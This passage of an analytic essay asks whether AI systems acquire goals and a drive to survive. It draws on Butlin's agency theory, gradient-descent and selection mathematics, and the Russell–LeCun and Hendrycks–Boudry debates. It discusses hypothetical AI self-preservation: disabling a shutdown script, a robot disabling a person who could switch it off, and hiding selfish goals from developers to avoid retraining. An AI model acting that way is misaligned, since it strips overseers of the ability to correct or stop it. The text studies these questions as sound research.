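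AlexNet passes the test. Patterns of activity in the network correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects those patterns to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin concludes that Dretske's theory is too permissive, and proposes the "instrumental view" instead. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if

- it responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that involves learning, and
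- that process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes.

AlexNet, an image classifier, fails because its answers do not affect its later inputs, whereas DQN, the Atari-playing program, passes because it learns to make moves for the points they lead to.

For Butlin, learning from reward is not enough to make a program an agent. A program choosing among slot machines with different payout rates can learn which one pays best, but its choices never change the situation it faces next, so it has no use for moves that set up later moves. A program that only calculates the best route from a complete model of its environment, supplied by its makers, is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

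Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement-learning agent does in every situation, then train a second network by supervised learning to give the same outputs. The two behave identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because it learned its outputs from their consequences, while the copy learned them by matching the recording. By the same reasoning, a system remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, since it still produces outputs it learned from their consequences.

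People who think agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept. Discussing similar theories of mental representation, the philosopher Cao observes that historical accounts fit poorly with many people's intuitions about Swampman and with the practice of cognitive scientists, who often explain a system by how it works now. Butlin accepts the consequence that a newly formed Swampman would not be an agent. For safety, however, the copy matters as much as the original, at least in the situations the recording covers.

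Butlin attributes functions to features of a system and goals to the whole system, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over an episode. In this minimal sense, a system has a goal if learning has shaped its outputs according to how much they contribute to reward over an episode. The system need not represent the reward or have any aim in mind. Showing that it has a final goal, meaning an outcome it pursues for its own sake, would require further evidence.

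### Language models after reinforcement learning

By Butlin's standard, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent. Its predictions during training have no effect on the text it receives next, so it cannot learn to choose one word for the sake of later words. When people use the model, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but it was not trained to exploit this. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a game-playing program may need thousands of intermediate steps before it earns any reward, whereas a predictor is scored immediately, so training does not reward it for taking such steps.

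Training a model only to predict words does not mean that it can only predict words. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. A model trained this way may still write a competent plan for a character who wants to avoid being switched off. If software then carries out the plan, the effects will be the same whether or not Butlin would count the model as an agent.

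Developers of leading models continue training them after pretraining. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents trained with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. In RLVR, where a program checks the answer, each word the model writes becomes part of its later input, and the reward depends on the result of the whole attempt.

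Reinforcement learning that strengthens a language model's successful attempts seems to meet Butlin's conditions for having goals. Butlin accepts that a simple method called Monte Carlo control meets them. In this method, a program plays whole episodes, averages the total reward that followed each move, and then favours the moves with the best averages, without having to represent which situation a move leads to. The language model's training uses the same kind of information, so heavy training of this sort should give the model goals in Butlin's thin sense.

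According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin has since classed a basic chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case because it may be able to learn within a conversation. A chatbot trained on human feedback qualifies, but only at the level of individual tokens, because its training scores replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations. Without having learned to steer an hour-long discussion, it may still choose its opening words because they lead to a better reply. If training uses tasks with hundreds of steps, the model can learn to act to bring about much later results, and a shutdown halfway through could prevent it from getting the reward.

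Reinforcement learning may still explain only some of what such a model does. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of their outputs. For example, reward might explain why a model checks its answers, while pretraining might explain its phrasing. So we can't conclude that a particular act of self-protection was an action in Butlin's sense just because the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

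Having a goal is also different from pursuing it well. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most did not use them fully. For example, most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task.

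*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for instrumental value in models' preferences using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. One starting situation might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good outcome, and the other a 20 per cent chance. In more capable models, the values placed on the starting situations were more consistent with the values placed on the outcomes. This is evidence of instrumental structure, but it doesn't show how that structure arose. A model could have learned the pattern from text written by people, who also prefer better odds.

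### A robot that detours to a charger

Suppose a simulated robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers and nothing for charging its battery. It reaches a junction with its battery low. It can either go straight on and deliver one parcel before the battery dies and the episode ends, or reach a charger in two moves and keep delivering.

Suppose the robot has learned that the best move from the charger, with a full battery, is worth 40 points. With a discount of 0.9 and old estimates of 0, the correction for the move onto the charger is 0 + 0.9 × 40 − 0 = 36. If the robot applies that correction in full, the next correction for the turn towards the charger is 0 + 0.9 × 36 − 0 = 32.4. Going straight on is worth 10, so the robot learns to take the detour.

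On the selected-effects theory, as Garson extends it, the detour is for recharging. The robot kept the disposition to detour, rather than one to go straight on, because recharging let it make more deliveries. If the charger has a blue light, the detour also takes the robot to the light, but that isn't the detour's function. If someone moves the light to a broken charger and the robot follows it there, the detour fails to perform its function.

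On Cummins's theory, the detour's function is to recharge the battery, because recharging contributes to the robot's capacity to deliver parcels all day. An engineer could find this out by watching the robot and draining its battery, without knowing how it was trained. The detour is teleonomic in Mayr's sense because a program, here the stored values, steers the robot towards the charger. It would also be teleonomic if the program were a rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

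A habit of turning left at one junction is too narrow to be a drive. To have a drive, the robot would have to find its way to a charger from unfamiliar rooms, around blocked corridors and during different errands, which is roughly what Shea means by robustness. A selected-effects theorist could call this tendency a drive to stay in operation if training preserved it because it kept the robot running. A causal-role theorist would require only that the tendency keeps the robot running. Mayr's account requires an internal program that steers the robot towards being charged.

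None of this requires the robot to want anything. The Sorbonne slides describe the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees no value in doing so. Butlin uses the case to argue that a desire is more than a state that leads to action. Radioman may not desire to turn on radios, but he has a drive to do so in the sense used here.

Suppose a second robot learns a map of its building and plans its route by comparing how many parcels each option would let it deliver. During training its battery never runs low and there are no chargers, so training can neither strengthen nor weaken a tendency to charge. Its makers then fit an ordinary battery and add chargers to the map. The robot calculates that charging would let it deliver more parcels, so it detours to a charger. It will do the same in any building it has a map of, on any errand long enough to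 make charging worthwhile.

This robot has a standing tendency to stay in operation, which plays the same causal role as in the robot that learned from reward. But training favoured only the ability to plan deliveries, so the tendency has no history of being selected for. Millikan could say that charging has a derived function, like the octopus's new skin pattern, but that function would come from the history of the planning ability, not from any earlier benefit of charging. Someone who insists that drives require evolution could refuse to call this tendency a drive, but the robot would still go to the charger.

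A third robot learns by supervised training on recordings of the first. Training strengthened its tendency to turn towards the charger because turning matched the recordings, and would have done so even if the charger had never worked. Butlin would not count the turn as an action, even though it recharges the battery.

On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell the three robots apart. But suppose only one parcel is left, and the battery has just enough charge to deliver it. The planning robot would deliver the parcel without charging first, because charging no longer helps. The other two might well go to the charger first if their training never included the end of a delivery round.

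## How close gradient descent is to natural selection mathematically

The equations for natural selection and gradient descent look much alike, even though selection works through births and deaths while gradient descent calculates which way to change a model's parameters. Several proofs show that mutation and selection become gradient descent under certain conditions. These proofs would be a good reason to expect similar results from both processes if the conditions held for real animals and real training runs, but most of the conditions hold only approximately and some do not hold at all.

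### The Price and Lande equations

Suppose half the hares in a population bolt when a fox is 20 metres away and the other half wait until it is 10 metres away, so the average bolting distance is 15 metres. The early bolters leave 1.2 times the average number of offspring and the late bolters 0.8 times. If young hares bolt at the same distance as their parents, 60 per cent of the next generation will be early bolters and the average bolting distance will be 16 metres.

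The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the same answer and works for any trait. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

change in the average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ)

Here θ is the trait, w is relative fitness (an individual's offspring divided by the average number of offspring) and Δθ is how much the trait changes from parent to offspring. The covariance (Cov) is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. For the hares, it is the average of w × θ minus the average of θ, or (1.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10)/2 − 15 = 1 metre. The second term covers changes from parent to offspring. If every young hare let the fox come half a metre closer than its parent did, this term would be −0.5 and the average would rise by only half a metre.

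This equation only defines the change in an average and splits it into two parts. It therefore contains no biology, and we can't use it to predict anything until we supply the fitnesses.

The covariance can also be written as the variance of the trait multiplied by the change in relative fitness per unit of the trait. In the hare population, the variance of bolting distance is 25 and relative fitness rises by 0.04 for each extra metre, so the covariance is again 25 × 0.04 = 1. If the two groups bolted at 14 and 16 metres instead, the variance would be 1. The average would then rise by only 0.04 metres, although the advantage per metre is the same, because selection depends on variation.

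Selection on one trait can also change another. Suppose hares that bolt early tend to have longer legs, and the covariance between bolting distance in metres and leg length in centimetres is 2. Average leg length will then rise by 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 centimetres, even if longer legs make no difference to survival.

Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, covers any number of traits that follow a bell curve:

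change in average traits = G × slope of ln(mean fitness)

G holds the heritable variances and covariances. The slope is how steeply the logarithm of the population's mean fitness rises as each average trait increases. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this "literally gradient ascent". A gradient-descent step has the same form, with the learning rate replacing G and the downhill slope of the loss replacing the slope of log fitness.

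### Frank's general law

Frank combines these results in a single law:

change = M·f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M sets how far a given force moves each trait or weight. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ is noise. The table compares natural selection with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adds a memory of earlier steps.

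| | Natural selection | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | slope of fitness against traits | slope of performance against weights | the same |
| Metric | variances and covariances in the population | one learning rate for all weights | a separate step size for each weight, smaller where recent slopes were steep or noisy |
| Bias | differences between offspring and parents | none | momentum from earlier steps |
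| Noise | chance | random choice of training examples | the same |

Frank gets from a population to one network by letting the population shrink towards a single point. The slope of the line fitted to its members' fitness then becomes the ordinary gradient. In nature, the population's own variation sets the metric, but that variation shrinks to zero in this limit, so in training a developer or an algorithm chooses the metric instead.

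Strong selection uses up variation because better variants replace the others, and Frank notes that mutation can take a while to restore it. A learning rate, by contrast, falls only if someone lowers it. Plain gradient descent also has no covariances in its metric, so it would not change leg length in the hare example. Side effects arise instead because a network may use the same weight for several behaviours, so a change that improves one behaviour will alter the others.

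The law is general enough to cover Bayesian updating too, with hypotheses in place of variants and the probability each assigns to the data in place of fitness. No one expects a list of hypotheses to develop a survival instinct, so sharing this mathematical form can't be enough to produce one. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer considers it a real unification but objects that it only classifies. It can be used to sort an algorithm into its parts, but not to determine which evolutionary mechanisms, if any, could implement that algorithm. Grimmer also objects that Frank adds the noise term to complete the law, without deriving it from how chance operates in populations.

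### Small steps and large ones

Suppose a trait x has fitness exp(−x²/2), which is highest at x = 0. If we define the loss as minus the logarithm of fitness, the loss is x²/2 and its slope is x.

Suppose the values of x in a population follow a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 0.01. Selection multiplies the number of individuals at each value of x by their fitness, which produces another bell curve with mean 2/(1 + 0.01) = 1.980. A gradient step from 2 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives 2 − 0.01 × 2 = 1.980. The results are the same to three decimal places.

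If the variance and the learning rate are both 1, selection moves the mean to 2/(1 + 1) = 1, while the gradient step goes to 2 − 1 × 2 = 0.

They differ because the gradient step treats the slope at 2 as constant. In the wide population, many individuals are already close to 0, where fitness is nearly flat. Lande's equation accounts for them, and its slope is 2/(1 + variance), which is 1.98 for the narrow population but only 1 for the wide one. The gradient step happens to land on the best value here, but with a learning rate of 3 it would go to −4, twice as far from the best value as it started. A population with a variance of 3 would move to 0.5.

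Even with small steps, the two processes can diverge over time, because selection reduces the population's variance as well as shifting its mean. Without mutation, the narrow population's mean falls to 1.0 after 100 generations, while 100 gradient steps at a rate of 0.01 reach 0.73. If mutation restores the variance to 0.01 after every generation, the population's mean reaches 0.74. So the two processes stay close only if the steps are small compared with the curvature of the landscape and something keeps replacing the variation that selection removes.

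### Proofs that start from random mutation

Mutations don't know which way is downhill, but a process that keeps some and discards others can follow the gradient anyway. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove this for a single network that changes as follows:

- Add a small random number to every weight.
- If the loss does not rise, keep the change.
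- If the loss rises, keep the change with probability exp(−β × rise), and otherwise go back to the old weights.

The number β sets how strict the test is. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule and use it to simulate particles.

If the network kept every mutation, uphill and downhill moves would cancel out on average. Rejecting some of the uphill moves leaves more downhill moves than uphill ones, and the steeper the slope, the more uphill moves the rule rejects. Whitelam and colleagues show that for very small mutations, the average movement is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of the random number.

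With β = 10 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.0005. On a slope of 2, the average move per trial is 0.001, but a typical mutation is ten times as large. Any one trial therefore looks like a random jump, and the downhill trend takes about 100 trials to match the accumulated noise. If the network never accepts a mutation that raises the loss, the average move still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on the steepness.

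The result holds for networks of any design, and Whitelam and colleagues still observed the match in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. It does not require a population, but it also does not cover richer evolutionary methods, in which networks exchange information or change their structure. The dynamics of those methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

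Grimmer accepts the mathematics but thinks it has no scientific use for evolutionary biologists. The Metropolis rule comes from physics, and β is an inverse "temperature" that populations do not have. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. To match that, the environment would have to cool on a schedule, or the species' mutation rate would have to fall. The proof still holds as a result about training methods, but this criticism weakens any inference from it about what training will have in common with living things.

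Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a model used by population geneticists and named after John Gillespie and Allen Orr. The model assumes that each individual carries a single copy of its genes. It also assumes that selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each new mutation has time to spread through the population without competing with others. In the neural network version, a program tries random changes to the weights, tests each one separately and keeps the best. As the number of tries grows without limit and the permitted change shrinks towards zero, the chosen change converges on average to a step of stochastic gradient descent, if the loss surface is smooth and not flat.

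The condition of unlimited tries is hard to meet. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies close to the gradient. The chance of falling within 45 degrees of it is about 15 per cent with three weights but about 1 in 10¹⁶ with 100 weights. Random mutation can still make progress through many slightly helpful steps, but in a network with billions of weights it can't come close to the gradient in one step. Kucharavy and colleagues also point out that large learning rates help networks perform well on new data, so practical training often falls outside the small-step limit.

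Gradient descent matches natural selection most closely when the search starts from something that already works well. A species whose environment has just changed is usually in this position, since its ancestors were adapted to similar conditions and few of the possible mutations would help. A pretrained language model at the start of fine-tuning is also in this position. The mathematical comparison may therefore fit the later stages of training better than the earliest steps from random weights.

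### What noise can favour

Noise can make both processes favour a trait that the score doesn't measure directly. Suppose one genotype has a fitness of 1.0 but its mutants have 0.5, while another genotype and its mutants all have 0.9. If 40 per cent of offspring carry a mutation, the first type averages 0.8 and the second 0.9, so the second spreads. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and it has appeared in experiments with digital organisms.

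Kucharavy and colleagues relate the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection to "flat minima", settings where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. One hypothesis is that noisy training finds flat minima because only they can withstand the noise, and that this is why trained networks cope with new data. The hypothesis has supporting evidence but also counter-examples. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that a network has several ways to recognise the same feature.

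Small changes to the weights do less damage to a network at a flat minimum, so in a sense training has favoured persistence. But this robustness is a property of the weights and does not make the network do anything to protect them.

### Is "equivalence" the right word?

In a simple model of natural selection, an organism splits in two, the copies mutate slightly with no preferred direction, and the fitter copy is more likely to become the next parent. On average, the lineage moves along the gradient of fitness. Natural selection in this model therefore resembles stochastic gradient descent, though the average direction alone doesn't show that the two processes are the same.

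However, the result is almost inevitable. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the steps are too small for the curvature of the landscape to matter, so only the gradient can give the average step a direction. Nearly any method that makes small blind changes and favors the better ones would produce the same result.

The steps need not be the same length in gradient descent and the two-copy model. In ordinary gradient descent, doubling the slope doubles the step. In the two-copy model, how the step changes with the slope depends on how strongly a difference in fitness affects which copy survives, and the change need not be proportional.

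The noise in gradient descent also differs from random mutation. Suppose half of the training examples push two weights up and the other half push both down by the same amount. The average push is zero, but any small random batch will probably contain more of one kind than the other, so the two weights wander up and down together, whereas random mutations would move them independently. "Fitness" also has a different meaning in this model, where it is a separate score that influences which copy survives, than in biology, where it generally means the number of descendants an individual can expect.

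Engineers often change step sizes without thinking that they have left gradient descent behind. Similarly, a simplified comparison with natural selection can still show which of two behaviours will become stronger, because that can be worked out from the direction of the average step. The comparison is less reasonable when many different networks would score equally well. If some of those networks resist being switched off and others do not, the average slope favours neither kind, so the outcome depends on the starting point, the step size and the noise, which are the details that differ between the two processes.

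### Gradient descent as a single lineage

Grimmer tries to repair the comparison by deriving gradient methods from population genetics. The derivation starts with a large asexual population whose genotypes are lists of continuous numbers, like a network's weights. Mutation is random and equally strong in every direction. An individual's fitness depends on its genotype and environment, but not on the rest of the population.

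Instead of tracking everyone, Grimmer follows one small group. Its average moves by the group's variance times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as the learning rate. Mutation makes the group wider in every generation, and the approximation fails if the group gets too wide. The simulation therefore picks out a narrower part of the group at random and follows that part from then on. Its average usually differs a little from the whole group's average, so each choice adds a random jump. In the simplest case, the jump must satisfy

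variance of the jump = mutation variance − (new group variance − old group variance)

Suppose mutation adds 0.0001 to the variance each generation. The jump must then have a variance of 0.0001 if the developer holds the learning rate at 0.01, or 0.0011 if the developer cuts the rate from 0.010 to 0.009 in one step. Because a variance can't be negative, the learning rate can never rise by more than 0.0001 per generation.

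With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual lineage. So do many versions of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Random batches of data correspond to environments that change between generations. This partly answers the objection about weights that wander together, since a run of cold winters could also push two traits in the same direction.

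Adam differs from an evolving population because its momentum keeps the weights moving in their old direction even when the gradient is zero. A population with no fitness gradient can only drift at random. Grimmer changes the momentum so that it amplifies the current gradient along directions that worked before, but produces no movement when that gradient is zero. Frank's law can accommodate ordinary Adam by including momentum in the bias term. Whether Adam resembles evolution therefore depends on whether the comparison requires a shared mathematical form or a process that a population could go through.

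Ordinary training runs don't add the noise that Grimmer's result requires. They also follow only one lineage, so they leave out competition between lineages. To recover the evolution of the whole population, one would have to simulate many lineages and give more weight to those that had accumulated more fitness.

Grimmer uses a maze to illustrate the difference. Fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, zero in the walls and higher beyond the exit. A single lineage has no slope to follow in the corridors, so it gets out only through random jumps. The whole population gets out without luck, because mutation spreads it along the corridors until some members reach the exit.

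### The missing pool of candidates

Another objection is that gradient descent is not selection, however well the equations match, because it has no population of variants to choose from. One can describe it as choosing the best of all possible small steps, but the other steps are never tried, so none of them is observed to do worse.

The proofs do not remove this objection. They show that two procedures reach the same result on average, but the procedures can do so while working in different ways. A theory of function like Garson's requires some things to outlast others, so whether it applies depends on how a procedure works, not on its average result.

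The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the system tries alternatives. A language model's attempts at the same mathematics problem form a pool of candidates even though there is only one network, and the covariance between a behaviour and its reward is a good guide to whether that behaviour will become more common.

### Who sets the score

Both processes amplify whatever raises a score, without foresight, but the scores are very different. In the Price equation, fitness is how much each variant's share of the population actually grows, not a separate measure used to select variants, so survival affects the score in every generation. In training, developers choose the score, and they may choose one that is unaffected by whether the model is switched off.

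The assumption that fitness does not depend on the rest of the population also matters here, because it excludes cases such as territorial defense from Grimmer's derivation. Defending a territory benefits an animal because others would otherwise take it, and the benefit depends on how many rivals there are and how hard they fight. A network trained on a fixed collection of texts has no such rivals, but a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself does, since its best strategy changes as its opponents improve.

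The covariance term puts an exact number on the difference between the scores. Suppose a language model trains on tasks during which a script is sometimes about to shut it down, and the model disables the script in half of its attempts. If those attempts earn an average reward of 6 and the others earn 4, dividing by the overall average of 5 gives relative rewards of 1.2 and 0.8. If we count an attempt as 1 when the model disables the script and 0 when it does not, the covariance is 1.2/2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and training will tend to strengthen the behaviour. If both kinds of attempt earn 5, the covariance is zero. If the developers deduct 4 points for disabling the script, so that those attempts earn 2, the covariance is negative and training works against self-preservation.

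The calculation also depends on the model disabling the script in some training attempts and leaving it alone in others. If the model never disables the script, reward has no variation in that behaviour to act on, just as reward could not teach charging to the delivery robot whose battery never ran low. The behaviour could still become more likely indirectly, if rewards for getting around other obstacles also make the model more likely to get around a shutdown script.

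## Arguments from the history of living things

We can't tell from the mathematics of selection and training whether either process favours self-preservation until we know what raises the score. Many writers have looked instead to the history of life, and have drawn opposite conclusions. Some argue that machines will have no drive to survive because they did not evolve. Others argue that AI systems are already evolving as companies compete, and will become selfish as animals did. Another argument starts from the fact that humans use contraception, even though natural selection favoured their ancestors for having children.

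### No evolution, no survival instinct

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Their argument has roughly these steps:

- Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
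- Animals pursue survival because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems as an instinct.
- AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to develop the instinct.
- An intelligent machine will therefore serve whatever goals people set for it.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate others. They also note that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

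The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that being smart is different from wanting something. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because a competitive process produced human brains. A machine with a different history could reason without having those goals.

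This is a good reason not to expect a machine to be ambitious merely because it is clever. But Zador and LeCun's third step shows only that one source of self-preservation is missing. Evolution may be the only process that has so far produced a drive to survive for its own sake, though an engineer could produce one by rewarding a robot only for staying switched on. But people who worry about shutdown care about self-protecting behaviour, which could have other sources. If intelligence finds means to goals, as Pinker's own definition has it, a sufficiently intelligent machine should notice that staying switched on is a means to most of them.

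### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. In Russell's simple model, a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button is part of the robot's best plan. Theorists have since proved more general results that include this model as a special case.

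Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1 and the person has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the robot. Even if nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power, its expected reward is higher if it presses the button (1) than if it leaves the person alone (0.98).

Zador replied that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because other people will retaliate. If pressing the button creates a 3 per cent chance that someone else stops the robot, its expected reward falls to 0.97, and it does better to leave the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Zador's point about violence is fair, but a robot that shields its off switch is protecting itself, so the example supports Russell's view that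 self-protection does not require evolution.

LeCun accepted that the robot would have a reason to protect itself but thought the problem manageable. He argued that the reason would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee. He thought that leaving safeguards out of the objective would be as foolish as building a car without brakes, and that engineers could change the objective if something went wrong. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can specify objectives well enough. He hoped they could, but worried that a more powerful system would be better at exploiting any gap in the objectives, and that someone might release a dangerous system even if good safeguards existed.

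LeCun gave Facebook as an example of people correcting a bad objective, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the company had nevertheless put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, but Facebook could easily correct the objective because the system had no way to resist.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, citing the fact that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. This is weak evidence, because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating its neighbours. The example also concerns dominance rather than self-preservation, and orangutans do try to stay alive. In Russell's model, the robot has exactly as much reason to stay on as to fetch coffee, and it has no other goals to weigh against staying on. A subgoal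 is weaker in a different way, since it should disappear when it stops being useful.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a more fundamental objection in a 2026 essay for Human Progress, arguing that people read too much into the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, but it doesn't resist being switched off one move before mate. Its goal is confined to the game. Boudry thinks developers should give AI systems similarly limited goals, to pursue only while running and always subject to further instructions.

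A chess program can't resist being shut down, because it can only make chess moves and models only the board. Like a delivery robot whose battery has never run low, it has had no occasion to protect itself. An agent that can read email and edit files may be able to discover a planned shutdown and interfere with it. A goal truly conditional on the agent not being shut down would remove its reason to interfere, but developers do not write a language model's goals directly. They have to train the condition into the model and then check that it holds in situations the training did not cover.

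### Whether only living things have aims

Some cognitive scientists think that a machine would need something like a living body to have any aims of its own. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Ezequiel Di Paolo explains this view with the example of a cell. A cell takes in matter and energy and uses them to rebuild its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to stay open enough to feed itself and closed enough to hold together, so it constantly adjusts what it lets in. Things are good or bad for the cell because its existence depends on them. (The organisational view of function relies on the same kind of self-maintenance.)

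Today's language models do not maintain themselves in this way. If a chatbot gives a terrible answer, its weights stay the same and the computers keep running. Di Paolo imagines a machine that would care about surviving. Its skills would fade when it didn't use them, but using them could make it overheat, so it would have to balance its work against its upkeep and might ask to postpone a job.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton agrees with Russell, and told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will derive the goal of surviving. Di Paolo's view is that this has the order reversed, because for a being that really cared, its own existence would come before any task.

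Di Paolo may be right about what caring is, but Russell's robot doesn't need to care about existing to press the button. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who rejects Hinton's argument, similarly concedes in the article that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

The same gap between inner life and behaviour appears in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026). Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that only a living, self-maintaining body can have experiences, so an AI that begs for its life is a mimic and we may unplug it. Their conclusion is about whether unplugging it does harm. Even without experiences, the machine in their thought experiment still begs, and one with other abilities might take further steps to avoid being unplugged.

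The claim that aims need life predicts that language models, if they have no stake in their own upkeep, will not put it ahead of every task as Di Paolo's imagined machine would. They could still protect themselves when a task or role calls for it. Reinforcement learning complicates this slightly, because a model's answers affect its weights during training. But a bad answer leads to a correction, not to a breakdown that the model must prevent to keep existing.

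### Selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun's third step also assumes that AI systems do not undergo natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will, because they meet Lewontin's three conditions:

- Variation: companies, armies and individuals will use many different AI agents, adapted to different jobs.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy them, modify them, or reuse their designs and training data.
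- Differential fitness: some systems spread more than others, as products do when they sell well and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become rare. For AI agents, he compares a system that follows the rule "don't break the law" with one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system can do everything the first can and more, so it should usually make more money, and more companies will adopt it.

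Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that helps a system's information spread, often at the expense of others, with or without intention. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's article, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for people to understand.

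Under such a broad definition, a system can be very selfish without any drive to preserve itself, as in Hendrycks's example of web browsers. Chrome spread because people found it useful, and it did not need to resist deletion. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer for a time, which helped the program persist, but this protection came from the company's decision and not from anything the program had learned.

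Hendrycks argues that agents will preserve themselves because they can achieve their goals only if they continue to function, which is Russell's argument about coffee. Selection follows when companies keep the agents that achieve the most. Hendrycks's argument therefore combines two routes to self-preservation, and someone who rejects Russell's reasoning will also find the evolutionary part less convincing.

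### Domestication

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, gives the most detailed reply. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that farm animals meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient, because a dog that attacks people usually dies early or never breeds.

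Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical natural selection, variation arises without foresight, changes are mostly small, and traits pass from parents to offspring. In AI development, by contrast, engineers choose many of the changes, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas from competitors. Most importantly, people choose which systems continue.

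Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses what gets selected. In their view, Hendrycks establishes that AI systems evolve in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The criticism is fair, because a breeder can ensure that self-preservation does not help a system survive.

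Domestication in this sense means human control of reproduction, and it does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Whether breeders understand what they are changing matters less than whether they control reproduction. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes, and they sometimes produced harmful crops, such as poisonous potatoes. Boudry and Friederich think that neural networks are similarly opaque, but that this does not make the selection blind.

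Competition between companies need not make the selection of AI systems blind. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators require it and crashes are bad for business. This works less well for dangers that customers can't see. Plane crashes are visible, but a company may not know that its AI agent would resist shutdown in a situation that has not yet come up.

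Hendrycks and others have suggested that an intelligent system could learn what its developers are looking for and hide any selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a valid objection to the evolutionary argument, but a system with some other long-range goal could also hide that goal to avoid retraining. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave such arguments out of their paper.

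In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the paper, Boudry (2025) admits that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and cry out in distress after thousands of years of breeding, which complicates the comparison. Domestication made them docile without removing their instinct to survive. Boudry would like AI systems to have no such instinct.

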